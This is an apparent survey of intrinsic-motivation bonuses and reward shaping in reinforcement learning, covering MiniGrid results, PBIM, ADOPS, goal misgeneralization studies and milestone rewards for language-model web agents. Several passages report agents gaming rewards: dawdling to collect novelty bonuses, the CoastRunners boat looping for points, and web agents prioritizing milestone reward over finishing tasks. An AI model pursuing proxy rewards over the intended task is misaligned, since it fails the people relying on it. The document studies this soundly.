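In DoorKey, the agent with the count bonus found the reward fastest and ended with the highest return. ICM came next. The other three agents had trouble learning the task, even though each had found the reward three times with most of its training left. The entropy agent found its first reward almost as soon as the count agent did but took four times as long to find its third. A bonus can therefore help an agent after its first success by bringing it back to the right area often enough to learn from the reward.

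These averages are rough. The count agent's mean of 496,000 frames has a standard deviation of 550,000. In FourRooms, the entropy agent's mean and standard deviation fit one run of about 12 million frames and four averaging about 21,000, so its poor result comes almost entirely from the one long run.

The count bonus did not make the agent faster on the easier tasks. In Empty, a single open room, the agent without a bonus found the goal after about 15,000 frames and the count agent after about 18,000. In RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, both agents took about 13,000 frames.

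The count bonus also did little harm to the final policy. Kayal and colleagues multiplied it by 0.005, so an observation earned a bonus of 0.005 the first time and 0.00005 after 10,000 repeats.

DIAYN is the closest of the four to a goal bonus, because each skill gets a reward for reaching its own kind of state. During practice, its skills reached the goal in FourRooms after about 2,000 frames, sooner than any other agent, but in the large DoorKey grid they never reached it in 25 million frames. A skill can earn its full reward by going to a particular corner, so ten skills may all go to different places without any of them picking up the key and then opening the door. Practising goals helps when they lie on the way to the reward, and DIAYN does not ensure that they do. The experiment also had no meta-controller to combine the skills, so it doesn't test h-DQN.

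### When the agent sees images

Those results came from agents that received a short code for each visible cell, giving its type, colour and status. When Kayal and colleagues gave the agents images instead, the ranking changed. There are too many possible images to count separately, so they used SimHash to reduce each image to a code of 16 plus or minus signs, which allows 65,536 codes. Counting these codes worked badly in most tasks. Two images that differ in an important way, such as whether a door is open, can get the same code, while trivial differences can give a familiar place a new code.

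In a smaller DoorKey grid, the entropy agent found its first reward after 27,000 frames, the agent without a bonus after 31,000, the count agent after 93,000 and the ICM agent after 445,000. The entropy agent also had a slightly higher final return than the others in DoorKey and FourRooms. Its bonus depends only on the agent's action probabilities, so the agent doesn't have to recognize places it has been before.

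The comparison between images and cell codes isn't entirely fair, because the image version of DoorKey used an 8 × 8 grid instead of 16 × 16, and Kayal and colleagues kept the bonus weights they had chosen for cell codes. Other weights might have made the image-based bonuses more useful.

### A bonus for taking too long

A count-based bonus fades over training unless the counts restart in every episode. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used counts that restart in each episode for the 8 × 8 DoorKey task. The agent got $\alpha/n$ on its $n$th visit to a cell in the current episode, where $\alpha$ is a weight the designer chose. Visits with and without the key were counted separately, so picking up the key made every cell new again, and the novelty bonus also served as an indirect goal bonus for the key.

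The same bonus gives the agent a reason to dawdle. Suppose it has visited its current cell $n$ times, and carrying on toward the goal is worth 1. Waiting one step pays $\alpha/(n+1)$ but delays everything else, which costs $1-\gamma$. Later waits on the same cell pay less, so waiting is worthwhile only if the next wait is, which requires

$$\frac{\alpha}{n+1} > 1-\gamma$$

With $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, each step of delay reduces the discounted return from the goal by 0.005. On a new cell, the next three waits give bonuses of 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063, so the agent gains by standing still for three steps. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, each step of delay reduces the return by 0.01 and the first wait gives a bonus of only 0.0025, so the agent should keep moving.

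The trained agents behaved much as this calculation predicts. At the lower setting, the bonus cut the training needed from 2.95 million steps to 1.46 million, but the trained agent took 37.3 steps per episode, compared with 35.9 without the bonus. At the higher setting, the agent learned the task only with the bonus, but the bonus made its final policy worse, at 62.0 steps per episode.

### Taking the bonus back

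Forbes and colleagues' remedy, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), lets the agent collect its bonuses as usual and then deducts them all on the last step. If the episode has $N$ steps, numbered from 0, and the agent gets a bonus $F_n$ at step $n$, its last bonus is replaced by

$$-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

Dividing by the discount makes up for the delay. For example, at $\gamma = 0.995$, a bonus of 0.02 received 30 steps before the end leads to a deduction of 0.0232 at the end. The discounted total of bonuses and deductions over the whole episode is zero.

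This extends the shaping theorem to bonuses that depend on the agent's history. At any moment, future bonuses will cancel against their own deductions, leaving only the deductions for bonuses the agent has already collected. These grow at exactly the rate at which discounting shrinks them, so the agent can't gain by delaying the end of the episode. Its next action can't change their discounted value, so they don't affect which action is best. The proof requires only that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it, so it also covers an ordinary goal bonus.

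Because the large final deduction comes on the same step as the task reward, an agent may learn at first to avoid reaching the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore made a normalized version that subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. Ordinary bonuses then average about zero, and so does the final deduction.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalized the method by letting the designer choose when to take each bonus back. With a delay of $D$ steps, the agent receives

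$$F_t - \frac{F_{t-D}}{\gamma^D}$$

and the last step settles whatever is still outstanding. A delay of zero cancels every bonus immediately, and a delay longer than the episode gives PBIM. They also proved that this general method, which they call generalized reward matching, can reproduce every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies.

The table combines both papers' results in DoorKey. The lowest and highest settings are the two described above, and the middle one is the same as the highest except that $\alpha$ is lowered to 0.02. Each cell gives the training steps needed, in millions, and the average episode length afterwards. All agents trained for 10 million steps.

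| | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 | not learned | not learned |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29; 37.1 | not learned | not learned |
| PBIM, normalized | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 1.01; 37.4 | 1.17; 37.6 | 1.18; 37.6 |

Taking each bonus back after ten steps worked best overall. The agent had time to benefit from the bonus, and the deduction came soon enough for it to learn that waiting gained it nothing. A one-step delay was less reliable. Without normalization, it failed at the middle setting and needed 5.86 million steps at the highest one, though that agent then had the shortest episodes of all, at 35.7 steps.

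PBIM has the same theoretical guarantee as the other versions, but at the two higher settings, agents trained with the normalized version still took more than 51 steps per episode at the end of training. The results appear to come from one training run per setting. Forbes and colleagues' significance tests compare episodes within those runs, so they don't measure how much results would vary if the agents were retrained.

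### Cliff Walking

Both papers also deliberately tested a bonus that was bad for the task. In Cliff Walking, the agent has to cross a grid from one bottom corner to the other without stepping into the cliff between them. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, stepping into the cliff gives -100 and ends the episode, and every other move gives -1. The best route takes 13 moves and gives a total reward of 88.

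A Q-learning agent can learn this without help. Forbes and colleagues gave it a bonus from random network distillation (RND), in which one network is trained to match the outputs of a fixed network with random weights. The bonus is the error between the two, which is large in unfamiliar states. They multiplied it by 1,000 and slowed the trained network's learning so that the bonus wouldn't fade.

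In the first paper, the agent with this bonus failed to reach the goal in 4,000 episodes, while the agent with normalized PBIM did as well as the one with no bonus. In the second, plain Q-learning found the best route in about 500 episodes, agents with the normalized repairs took about as long, and the agent with the unrepaired bonus took around 4,000. That last agent stopped exploring at random much earlier than its counterpart in the first paper, which may be why it found the route at all. In both papers, the repairs kept a useless bonus from doing much damage, but plain Q-learning did just as well.

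The evidence that PBIM speeds up learning in harder versions of this task is weaker. In the first paper, the agent with normalized PBIM earned more than the agent without a bonus on a grid 50 cells long, although no agent learned a stable route. In the second paper, which lists the same settings, the agent without a bonus was among the best.

### Why long episodes needed another method

Dividing by the discount is manageable only while episodes are short. In a 640-step DoorKey episode, a bonus from the first step comes back as a deduction about 25 times as large at $\gamma = 0.995$, and about 620 times as large at $\gamma = 0.99$. In Montezuma's Revenge, an episode can last 4,500 steps, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is

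$$\frac{1}{0.99^{4500}} \approx 4 \times 10^{19}$$

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) saw deductions of about this size when they tried PBIM on the game. The agent soon chose to stand still with a probability of almost 1, and it never scored. Taking each bonus back after one step avoided such large deductions, but the agent still scored less than an agent with an unrepaired RND bonus.

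They also tried PIES, an existing method that gradually reduces the bonus to zero, and set it to reach zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but as the bonus ran out, its score fell and never recovered. In this game, the agent still needed the bonus late in training.

Their replacement, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would reverse an action's rating on task reward alone, instead of making the bonuses cancel. The agent estimates future task reward and future bonus separately. If an action is worse than usual for the task but the bonus would make it look at least as good as usual overall, the program cuts the bonus. If an action is at least as good as usual for the task but looks worse overall, the program raises the bonus.

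Suppose the agent expects 1 in task reward and 0.5 in bonuses from its current state, for a total of 1.5. One action would reduce the expected task reward to 0.9 but give a bonus of 0.3 immediately and 0.4 later, for a total of 1.6. The program cuts the immediate bonus to just under 0.2, which brings the total just below 1.5. If the immediate bonus had been 0.15, the total would have been 1.45 and the program would not have changed it. An agent can therefore still earn more bonus for some actions than for others, which potential-based methods don't allow over a whole episode.

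All versions of ADOPS scored higher than the earlier repairs. The best version, which phased in the corrections during training, was the only one to beat the unrepaired bonus by a statistically significant margin ($p = 0.038$, with 20 runs each). Phasing them in makes sense because the corrections depend on the agent's own estimates, which are poor early on. The guarantee also assumes that these estimates are accurate and that training settles on a stable policy. Forbes and colleagues didn't test ADOPS in MiniGrid, where short episodes make the simpler repairs practical.

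### Changing the weight from state to state

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make the bonus larger where exploration is useful and smaller elsewhere. Their method, ACWI, trains a small network to give each state a weight $\beta(s)$ between 0.1 and 2. The agent's reward is then

$$r_{\text{task}} + 0.001\,\beta(s)\,r_{\text{bonus}}$$

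The network adjusts the weights to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus and the task reward that follows. For example, if surprises in one room tend to come before success, the network gives surprises in that room more weight.

ACWI with an ICM bonus was compared with PPO alone and with five fixed bonus weights from 0.1 to 2 on five MiniGrid tasks. Over five runs per task, agents using ACWI learned faster early on and varied less between runs in DoorKey, RedBlueDoors, KeyCorridor and UnlockPickup, where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box. ACWI didn't clearly raise the final scores. The best fixed weight differed from task to task, so much of ACWI's advantage is that the designer doesn't have to search for the right weight.

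In DoorKey and RedBlueDoors, the weights eventually fell to nearly 0.1. An ICM bonus normally shrinks by itself as predictions improve, but Nguyen and Nguyen rescaled the bonuses in every batch, so the largest ones stayed large. The falling weights partly restored the shrinking that this rescaling had removed. Unlike the potential-based repairs, ACWI doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

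ACWI had no clear advantage in the Empty room. Nguyen and Nguyen attribute this to the reward there being too rare to provide a correlation. ACWI does need some successes to learn from, so it can't help an agent find its first reward. But Kayal and colleagues' agents found the reward in a room of the same size much sooner than in DoorKey. It seems at least as likely that no part of an empty room is more worth exploring than any other, which would leave ACWI no useful weights to learn.

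### Optimizing only the task reward

Another way to protect the final policy is to use bonuses only to find which changes to it would help. Cho and Tran (2026) do this with IRPO, the method they introduce in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*. IRPO makes one copy of a base policy for each of several intrinsic rewards, then updates each copy a few times (five in their experiments) using only its own intrinsic reward. It measures how much task reward each copy earns and works backwards through the updates to find how the base policy should change so that its copies would earn more. Copies that earn more task reward have more influence on this change.

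IRPO returns an updated copy of the base policy, not the base policy itself. Cho and Tran illustrate this with a two-parameter policy, where task performance is best at $(0, 0)$ and the intrinsic reward is highest at $(0, -2)$. With a step size of 0.1, each update removes a fifth of the remaining distance to $(0, -2)$, so the base policy has to start at about $(0, 4.1)$ for five updates to end at $(0, 0)$. IRPO learns to start there, well away from the best policy for the task, and the copy it returns after five updates does the task well.

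Nachum and colleagues' Explore & Exploit agent also kept its bonus out of the task policy, but the task policy learned from the explorer's experience instead of its updates. Cho and Tran compared IRPO with several methods, including hierarchical learning, a newer version of RND and random changes to the policy's parameters, on tasks with discrete and continuous actions or states. IRPO scored higher than the other methods and needed less experience. It reached the best possible policy in the discrete tasks and came close in the continuous ones. However, it can find the best policy only if some starting point leads there in the chosen number of updates. Each additional intrinsic reward also needs its own copy and experience.

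### When a bonus is redundant

Whether a bonus helps also depends on what the agent can already learn from the task reward. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested this by changing only the task reward. Their main task was MysteryPath, a grid with an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember it until the end of the episode.

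The study used two bonuses that reset each episode. E3B gives a bonus at every step, and a larger one for observations unlike earlier ones. NovelD gives a bonus only the first time the agent sees an observation in an episode, and only if that observation is less familiar than the previous one. The table shows success rates for an agent with RetNet, one of five memory networks in the study, averaged over ten runs of 20 million steps.

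| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for success only | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Also a small cost for each step off the path | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Also a tiny reward for re-entering known cells | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Also 0.1 for each new step along the path | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |

The small penalty was 1/128 per step. An agent that knew the path would never incur it, so the penalty didn't change the best policy, but without a bonus every agent learned to stop trying. Either bonus solved this. The reward for known cells was also too small to change the best policy. Even if the episode never ended, collecting that reward at every step would be worth only about 0.16, compared with 1 for success. The reward still made learning harder for an agent without a bonus.

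When the task rewarded progress along the path, E3B made four of the five memory networks perform worse and made no real difference to the fifth. NovelD interfered less, and raised the success rate of one network, GatedDeltaNet, from 0.67 to 0.82. Rewarding the right kind of progress therefore removes most of the need for a bonus given at every step, though some bonuses can still help.

A bonus also can't make up for missing memory. With the success-only reward, E3B raised the score of a GRU, an older type of memory network, only from 0.14 to 0.18, and reduced the score of an agent without memory from 0.06 to zero. In a MiniGrid task where the agent has to find an object and remember it at a later junction, without a bonus three of the networks did no better than guessing. E3B raised their success rates by 0.42 to 0.48 because it got them to look at the object. In a third task, the agent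 was shown a sequence of symbols and had to repeat it in reverse. The agent couldn't influence what it saw, and neither bonus changed any network's score by more than 0.08.

The reward for steps along the path resembles a series of goal bonuses along the only correct route. With RetNet, this reward alone worked better than either novelty bonus combined with the success-only reward. However, the designer has to know where the path is to provide it.

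## Keys and chests: pursuing a subgoal that was never rewarded

An agent can learn to pursue a subgoal that never earned it a reward. In the keys-and-chests task, the agent earns reward only for the final result, yet it learns to collect keys it has no use for.

Matthew Barnett proposed the task in 2019. The agent moves around a maze containing keys and chests, and picks up any key it walks over. If it walks into a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, which uses up the key and earns a reward. Picking up a key earns nothing. Barnett suggested training the agent in mazes with many chests and few keys, then testing it in mazes with many keys and few chests. He expected it to learn to collect as many keys as possible, since it would come across chests on the way anyway.

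Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million steps in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner. Its average reward was much lower than in training.

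In an expanded version published in 2022, the researchers called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was trained for.

### Why training doesn't separate keys from chests

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the task with 3 keys and 10 chests in the training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, the most an agent can open is

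$$\min(k, c)$$

which is 3 in both kinds of maze. In a training maze, every key lets the agent open one more chest, so an agent that wants keys and an agent that wants chests behave almost identically. In a test maze, the last seven keys are useless.

Hoarding keys is also a cheap mistake at first. Suppose a surplus key is 10 steps out of the way and the agent still has three chests to open. At the study's discount factor of 0.999, the detour costs

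$$3 \times (1 - 0.999^{10}) \approx 0.03$$

or about 1% of the reward available. The greater danger is running out of time. Seven such detours take 70 steps, and an episode lasts at most 128.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then mixed some mazes with many keys into the training set. The agent kept collecting too many keys until these mazes made up about 10% of the set. With fewer, the missed chests had too little effect on the average reward. If hoarding made the agent miss one chest in every many-key maze, and 1% of mazes had many keys, it would lose an average of only 0.01 chests per episode.

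Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys partly because keys are less sparse than the task reward. That seems doubtful, because the agent opens about one chest for every key it collects in the training mazes, where chests are plentiful. The agent does collect a key before it opens a chest, though, and the reward soon follows. Unrewarded subgoals aren't always this easy to learn. In the laser grid that Molinghen and Lenaerts studied, methods designed to discover subgoals failed to find the ones that earned no reward, and did no better than general-purpose learners.

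Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same kind of hoarding with shields. Their agent gets 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. A shield earns nothing, but destroys the next monster that touches the agent. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the monsters were gone, and it switched to apples.

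The opposite mistake, ignoring a key that the agent does need, can have a similar cause. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes a seven-cell corridor with a key near one end and a door at the other. The agent observes both its position and whether it has the key, so unlike the agent in the six-state corridor, it has the information it needs. But it always starts near the key, so once it has learned the route, it has the key whenever it is in the right half of the corridor. It can then learn to act on its position alone. If it starts next to the door instead, it tries to open the door without the key.

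### The coin at the end of the level

Koch and colleagues' best-known example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, while still avoiding the obstacles and enemies.

They then trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. The more often the coin had moved in training, the less often the agent ignored it in the test, and even 2% made a large difference. Moving the coin a little in every level also breaks the link. Videos on the website for *Goal Misgeneralization* show an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level. It learned to go to the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where it had never seen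 one.

CoinRun has a simpler explanation than keys and chests. Running right happened to lead to the coin every time in training, but it isn't a means of getting the coin in general. A key, by contrast, is necessary for opening a chest. An agent that ignored keys would earn nothing, so the agent has to learn both to collect keys and when to stop.

### A wrong reward, a wrong goal or a lost skill

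An agent that behaves badly in a new situation may have one of three problems:

| Problem | Training reward | Skills in the new situation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | Wrong | Kept | The CoastRunners boat circles in a lagoon for points |
| Goal misgeneralization | Right | Kept | The maze agent hoards keys |
| Loss of skill | Right | Lost | An agent gets stuck when its view is upside down |

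Scoring the agent by its training reward separates the first problem from the other two. By that measure, the boat scored very well, while the key collector scores badly. To tell a wrong goal from a lost skill, an evaluator has to check whether the agent is competently doing something else.

Shah and colleagues saw both of these in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully and lost points at every wrong sphere. Their definition also requires that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that it could do the task well after a little extra training.

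A goal bonus can directly cause the first problem. Suppose a flat agent gets a bonus $b$ for each key as well as 1 for each chest. By the calculation above, a surplus key 10 steps away is worth the detour if $b$ is more than about 0.03 and there is time to spare. Hoarding keys would then be the correct behavior under this reward, and training on more varied mazes would teach the agent to do it more reliably.

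A key bonus would probably also strengthen key-seeking in practice, but this is an inference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted the keys their agents carried but never trained an agent with a reward for keys. Marklund and colleagues proved that rewarding a means to a goal can lead to the worst possible behaviour, but their proof used a three-state example with no keys or chests.

Splitting the agent into two levels would prevent the first problem, but probably not the second. In mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, an h-DQN meta-controller rewarded only for opening chests would learn that "get a key" was a good goal whenever a key was left. In a maze with 10 keys, it might keep choosing that goal, and the controller would carry it out perfectly. The meta-controller would have misgeneralized even though it never received the bonus. There is no obvious way for a bonus to cause the third problem,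 although a controller can fail at goals it hasn't practised.

### Whether the agent really has a goal

One could say that the agent wants keys, but it might instead have learned to collect all the keys and then open the chests, or to go to the nearest object of a certain shape. Some critics doubt that behaviour can ever settle such questions. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that any system with inputs and outputs can be seen as having a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° appears to have the goal of doing so, and a rock appears to have the goal of rolling downhill. Ruling these out requires a further standard, and the paper argues that the choice of standard is arbitrary. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that there is no objective way to measure whether a system is directed at a goal, and raises difficulties both for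 methods that look inside the system and for those that look only at behaviour.

Koch and colleagues reply that an agent has a goal, in their sense, if describing it that way helps to predict what it will do. Shah and colleagues likewise don't require the agent to represent the goal internally or to desire it. On this view, "it collects keys" is a useful description because it lets us predict that the agent will waste time in a maze full of keys.

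The 2022 version of Koch and colleagues' paper tries to measure this by comparing how well two kinds of model explain a path through a grid. One describes an agent heading for some cell, and the other describes a device that responds in a fixed way to what is in front of it. The test gave a path to the wrong cell a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and gave 0.07 to a path that wandered at random after the starting position changed. But the researchers had scripted these paths, so the result shows that the test can tell the two apart, not that the trained maze agents have goals. They also had to supply the list of possible goals, which is the kind of choice the critics call arbitrary.

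Another of their experiments makes it harder to name a single goal for the agent. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how much reward will follow. The estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall that ends the level, and having a coin in view made no noticeable difference. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, even though it estimated more reward for staying there. So the part that chooses actions had learned something like "move right", while the part that estimates reward had learned something like "be at the wall".

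Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers could decode a rough map of the model's position and the goal from its internal activity, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. This helps rule out that the model is just confused about where things are. It doesn't show why the model goes after a useless key, but since the researchers didn't train it on the task, the tendency must have come from its earlier training.

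### Predicting and preventing it

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in which goals agents learn. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, in some cases followed by a second object. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, most of them unfamiliar. Scores for how strongly an agent prefers each object, calculated from some of the pairs, correctly predicted which object it chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. This also supports the modest definition of a goal, because the description can predict new choices.

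Shape usually mattered more than colour. Koch and colleagues had found the reverse in their maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow gem preferred a yellow star to a red gem, so designers can't assume that either feature will generally matter more.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features the second goal didn't have. If the same is true of bonuses, an agent that gets a key bonus early in training may keep seeking keys after the designer removes it. Brown and Young changed the object the agent had to reach rather than a bonus, so this remains to be tested.

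The obvious remedy is to train on situations where the two goals conflict, but designers often don't know which situations those are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' solution is to have the training program look for levels with high regret:

$$\text{regret} = \text{best possible return in the level} - \text{the agent's return}$$

An agent that hoards keys has high regret in mazes where hoarding lowers its return, so the program uses more of those mazes. In theory, this solves the problem. An agent that observes the whole maze could have zero regret in every maze. If training reduces its worst regret to $\varepsilon$, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in every maze, however rare. Training to maximize average return gives no such guarantee. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent that fails completely in 1% of mazes can still be within 0.01 of the best average.

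The result depended on how well the program could estimate regret. One version calculated the best possible return exactly, by checking 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each maze. Combined with a method that makes altered copies of high-regret mazes, this prevented most of the hoarding even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original mazes had many keys. A more practical version instead used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the maze. With this estimate, the same method did worse than ordinary random training in keys and chests. If the agent has never opened more than one of the three chests in a maze, and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, so the program does not prioritize that maze for further training.

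*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests adding an estimator that rejects bad targets when agents propose their own. This could suit a hierarchical agent, but a surplus key is easy to reach, so the estimator would have to assess whether a target is useful as well as whether the agent can reach it.

The regret method also assumes that the reward is correct in the mazes it finds. If the reward included a large enough bonus for keys, an agent that hoarded them would have no regret, so the program would not correct the hoarding.

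## Milestone rewards for language-model agents

The regret method, like any other training method, needs a reward, but agents built on language models often receive one only at the end of a long task. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. As a web agent, it reads the task and the current page, writes a command such as "click element 12", and then reads the resulting page.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, write that agents usually receive a single score at the end of a task, such as for a correct answer or for code that passes its tests. A web agent that has to create a project and add three members to it may need a dozen clicks and keystrokes before it receives any reward.

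A language model already knows a lot about websites, so unlike the agent in the corridor, it doesn't start by acting at random. But it still wastes training when it rarely succeeds. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model attempts the same task several times and becomes more likely to repeat the actions from its better attempts. If it succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts per task, all eight fail with probability $0.95^8 = 0.66$, so it learns nothing from about two in three groups of attempts. When an attempt does succeed, the score doesn't show which steps mattered. A milestone reward addresses both problems by giving credit for partial progress.

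### A web agent with four milestones

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train web agents with a method called MiRA. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes a short list of milestones based on the task and the first page. The published examples have four each. For the task of setting up a project, the milestones are to open the "new project" page, enter the name and make the project public, create the project, and add the members. Gemini 2.5 Pro also checks after each step which milestones the agent has completed. A different model judges whether the whole task succeeded.

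A program turns the completed milestones into a progress score between 0 and 1. The score is $j/K$ when the agent completes the $j$th of $K$ milestones, and it rises linearly between milestones. It reaches 1 only at the end of the episode, so final steps such as checking the result still count as progress. For example, if the agent completes the first two of three milestones at steps 2 and 4 and the episode ends at step 9, its progress is 0.17 at step 1, 0.5 at step 3 and 0.87 at step 7.

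A network called the potential critic learns to predict this score from the current page and the agent's earlier actions. It learns only from successful attempts, so its predictions should rise along routes that have worked. If $P(s)$ is the predicted progress, the agent's reward at each step is

$$r' = r + \alpha\,[P(s') - P(s)]$$

where $r$ is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3, so going from no progress to full progress adds 0.3 to the reward of 1 for success.

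They tested the agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites such as a shop, a forum and a map:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B), an open model, before training | 6.4% |
| Gemma 3 after imitating demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Gemma 3 with WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 with MiRA | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with a milestone checklist | 32.1% |

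The best earlier open agent, a Llama 3.1 model trained with WebRL, scored 38.8%, and GPT-4o scored 13.9%. All these models are now outdated, so the useful comparisons are between agents with the same base model. Most of Gemma's improvement came from imitating demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues removed the potential critic from MiRA, the success rate levelled off at about 35%, so the milestone reward added about 8 percentage points.

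The Gemini agent with a checklist improved by 9 points without any training or reward. At each step, it reviewed which milestones it had completed and planned the next one. Milestones can therefore help an agent just by showing it what to do next.

### One policy, two rewards

Unlike h-DQN, MiRA trains a single policy on the sum of the milestone reward and the task reward. Wang and colleagues do keep one network that estimates only final success, but the policy's updates combine its estimates with the milestone reward. The size of the bonus therefore matters, as it does for any flat agent. They tried five weights:

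| Weight $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

With the largest weight, the agent did worse than with no milestone reward, and worse than the 30.9% that Gemma scored before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent learning to prioritize progress on milestones over finishing tasks. The percentages fit whole numbers of tasks out of 165, which would make the best weight nine tasks better than zero and the largest weight nine tasks worse. Either difference alone could be chance, but the drop of 18 tasks between the best weight and the largest is less likely to be.

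A large milestone weight $\alpha$ can favour an approach that never finishes the task. Suppose a cautious approach always completes three of the four milestones but never finishes, while a risky approach finishes with probability $p$ and otherwise makes no progress. Without discounting, the cautious approach earns $0.75\alpha$ and the risky one earns $p(1+\alpha)$. The task reward alone favours the risky approach whenever $p$ is above zero. With the milestone rewards included, the risky approach earns more only if $p$ is above 17% when $\alpha = 0.3$, or above 33% when $\alpha = 0.8$.

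Potential-based shaping would avoid this by taking back the progress reward when the episode ends. MiRA lets the agent keep that reward, and its formula also leaves out the discount factor, which is 0.9 in these experiments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't strictly meet the shaping theorem's conditions. Elsewhere they write that the milestone reward doesn't bias the agent away from the true task, but their results with large weights suggest that it can.

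In the corridor, h-DQN's critic only had to compare two state numbers, while MiRA relies on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong. An h-DQN meta-controller can also stop choosing a goal that doesn't lead to task reward, whereas MiRA's policy has to work with the milestones it is given. Learning the progress score from successful attempts gives some protection against useless milestones, but Wang and colleagues point out that the milestone reward does little for an agent that can't reach even the first milestone.

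One suggestion is to fade out the milestone reward during training, which might prevent lasting distortion. However, fading out the novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge made the agent perform worse.

### Completing the milestones and failing the task

Wang and colleagues came closest to counting such failures directly when they checked the quality of their milestones. For attempts by an agent trained with MiRA, they compared the milestones completed with the final result. Of the attempts that completed every milestone, 79% succeeded at the task and 21% failed. The published scores are consistent with 48 attempts completing every milestone and 10 of those failing.

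The milestones weren't all necessary either. Only 60% of successful attempts completed every one, because the agent sometimes found another route.

This count doesn't show that the milestone reward caused the failures. There is no matching figure for an agent trained without it, and the model that checked the milestones may have made mistakes. An agent can also reach some milestones and still fail at the end, for example by opening the right invoice but reporting the wrong total.

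Changes in how the agents failed are similarly hard to interpret. After imitation alone, Gemma got stuck repeating itself in about 33% of attempts. MiRA reduced this to about 21%, but the agent then got further and stopped on the wrong page or with the wrong answer in about 31%. However, Wang and colleagues saw this tendency in all their trained agents and attribute it to the high reward for ending a task successfully. The judge made it worse because it often checked that the agent had reached the right page without checking the answer.

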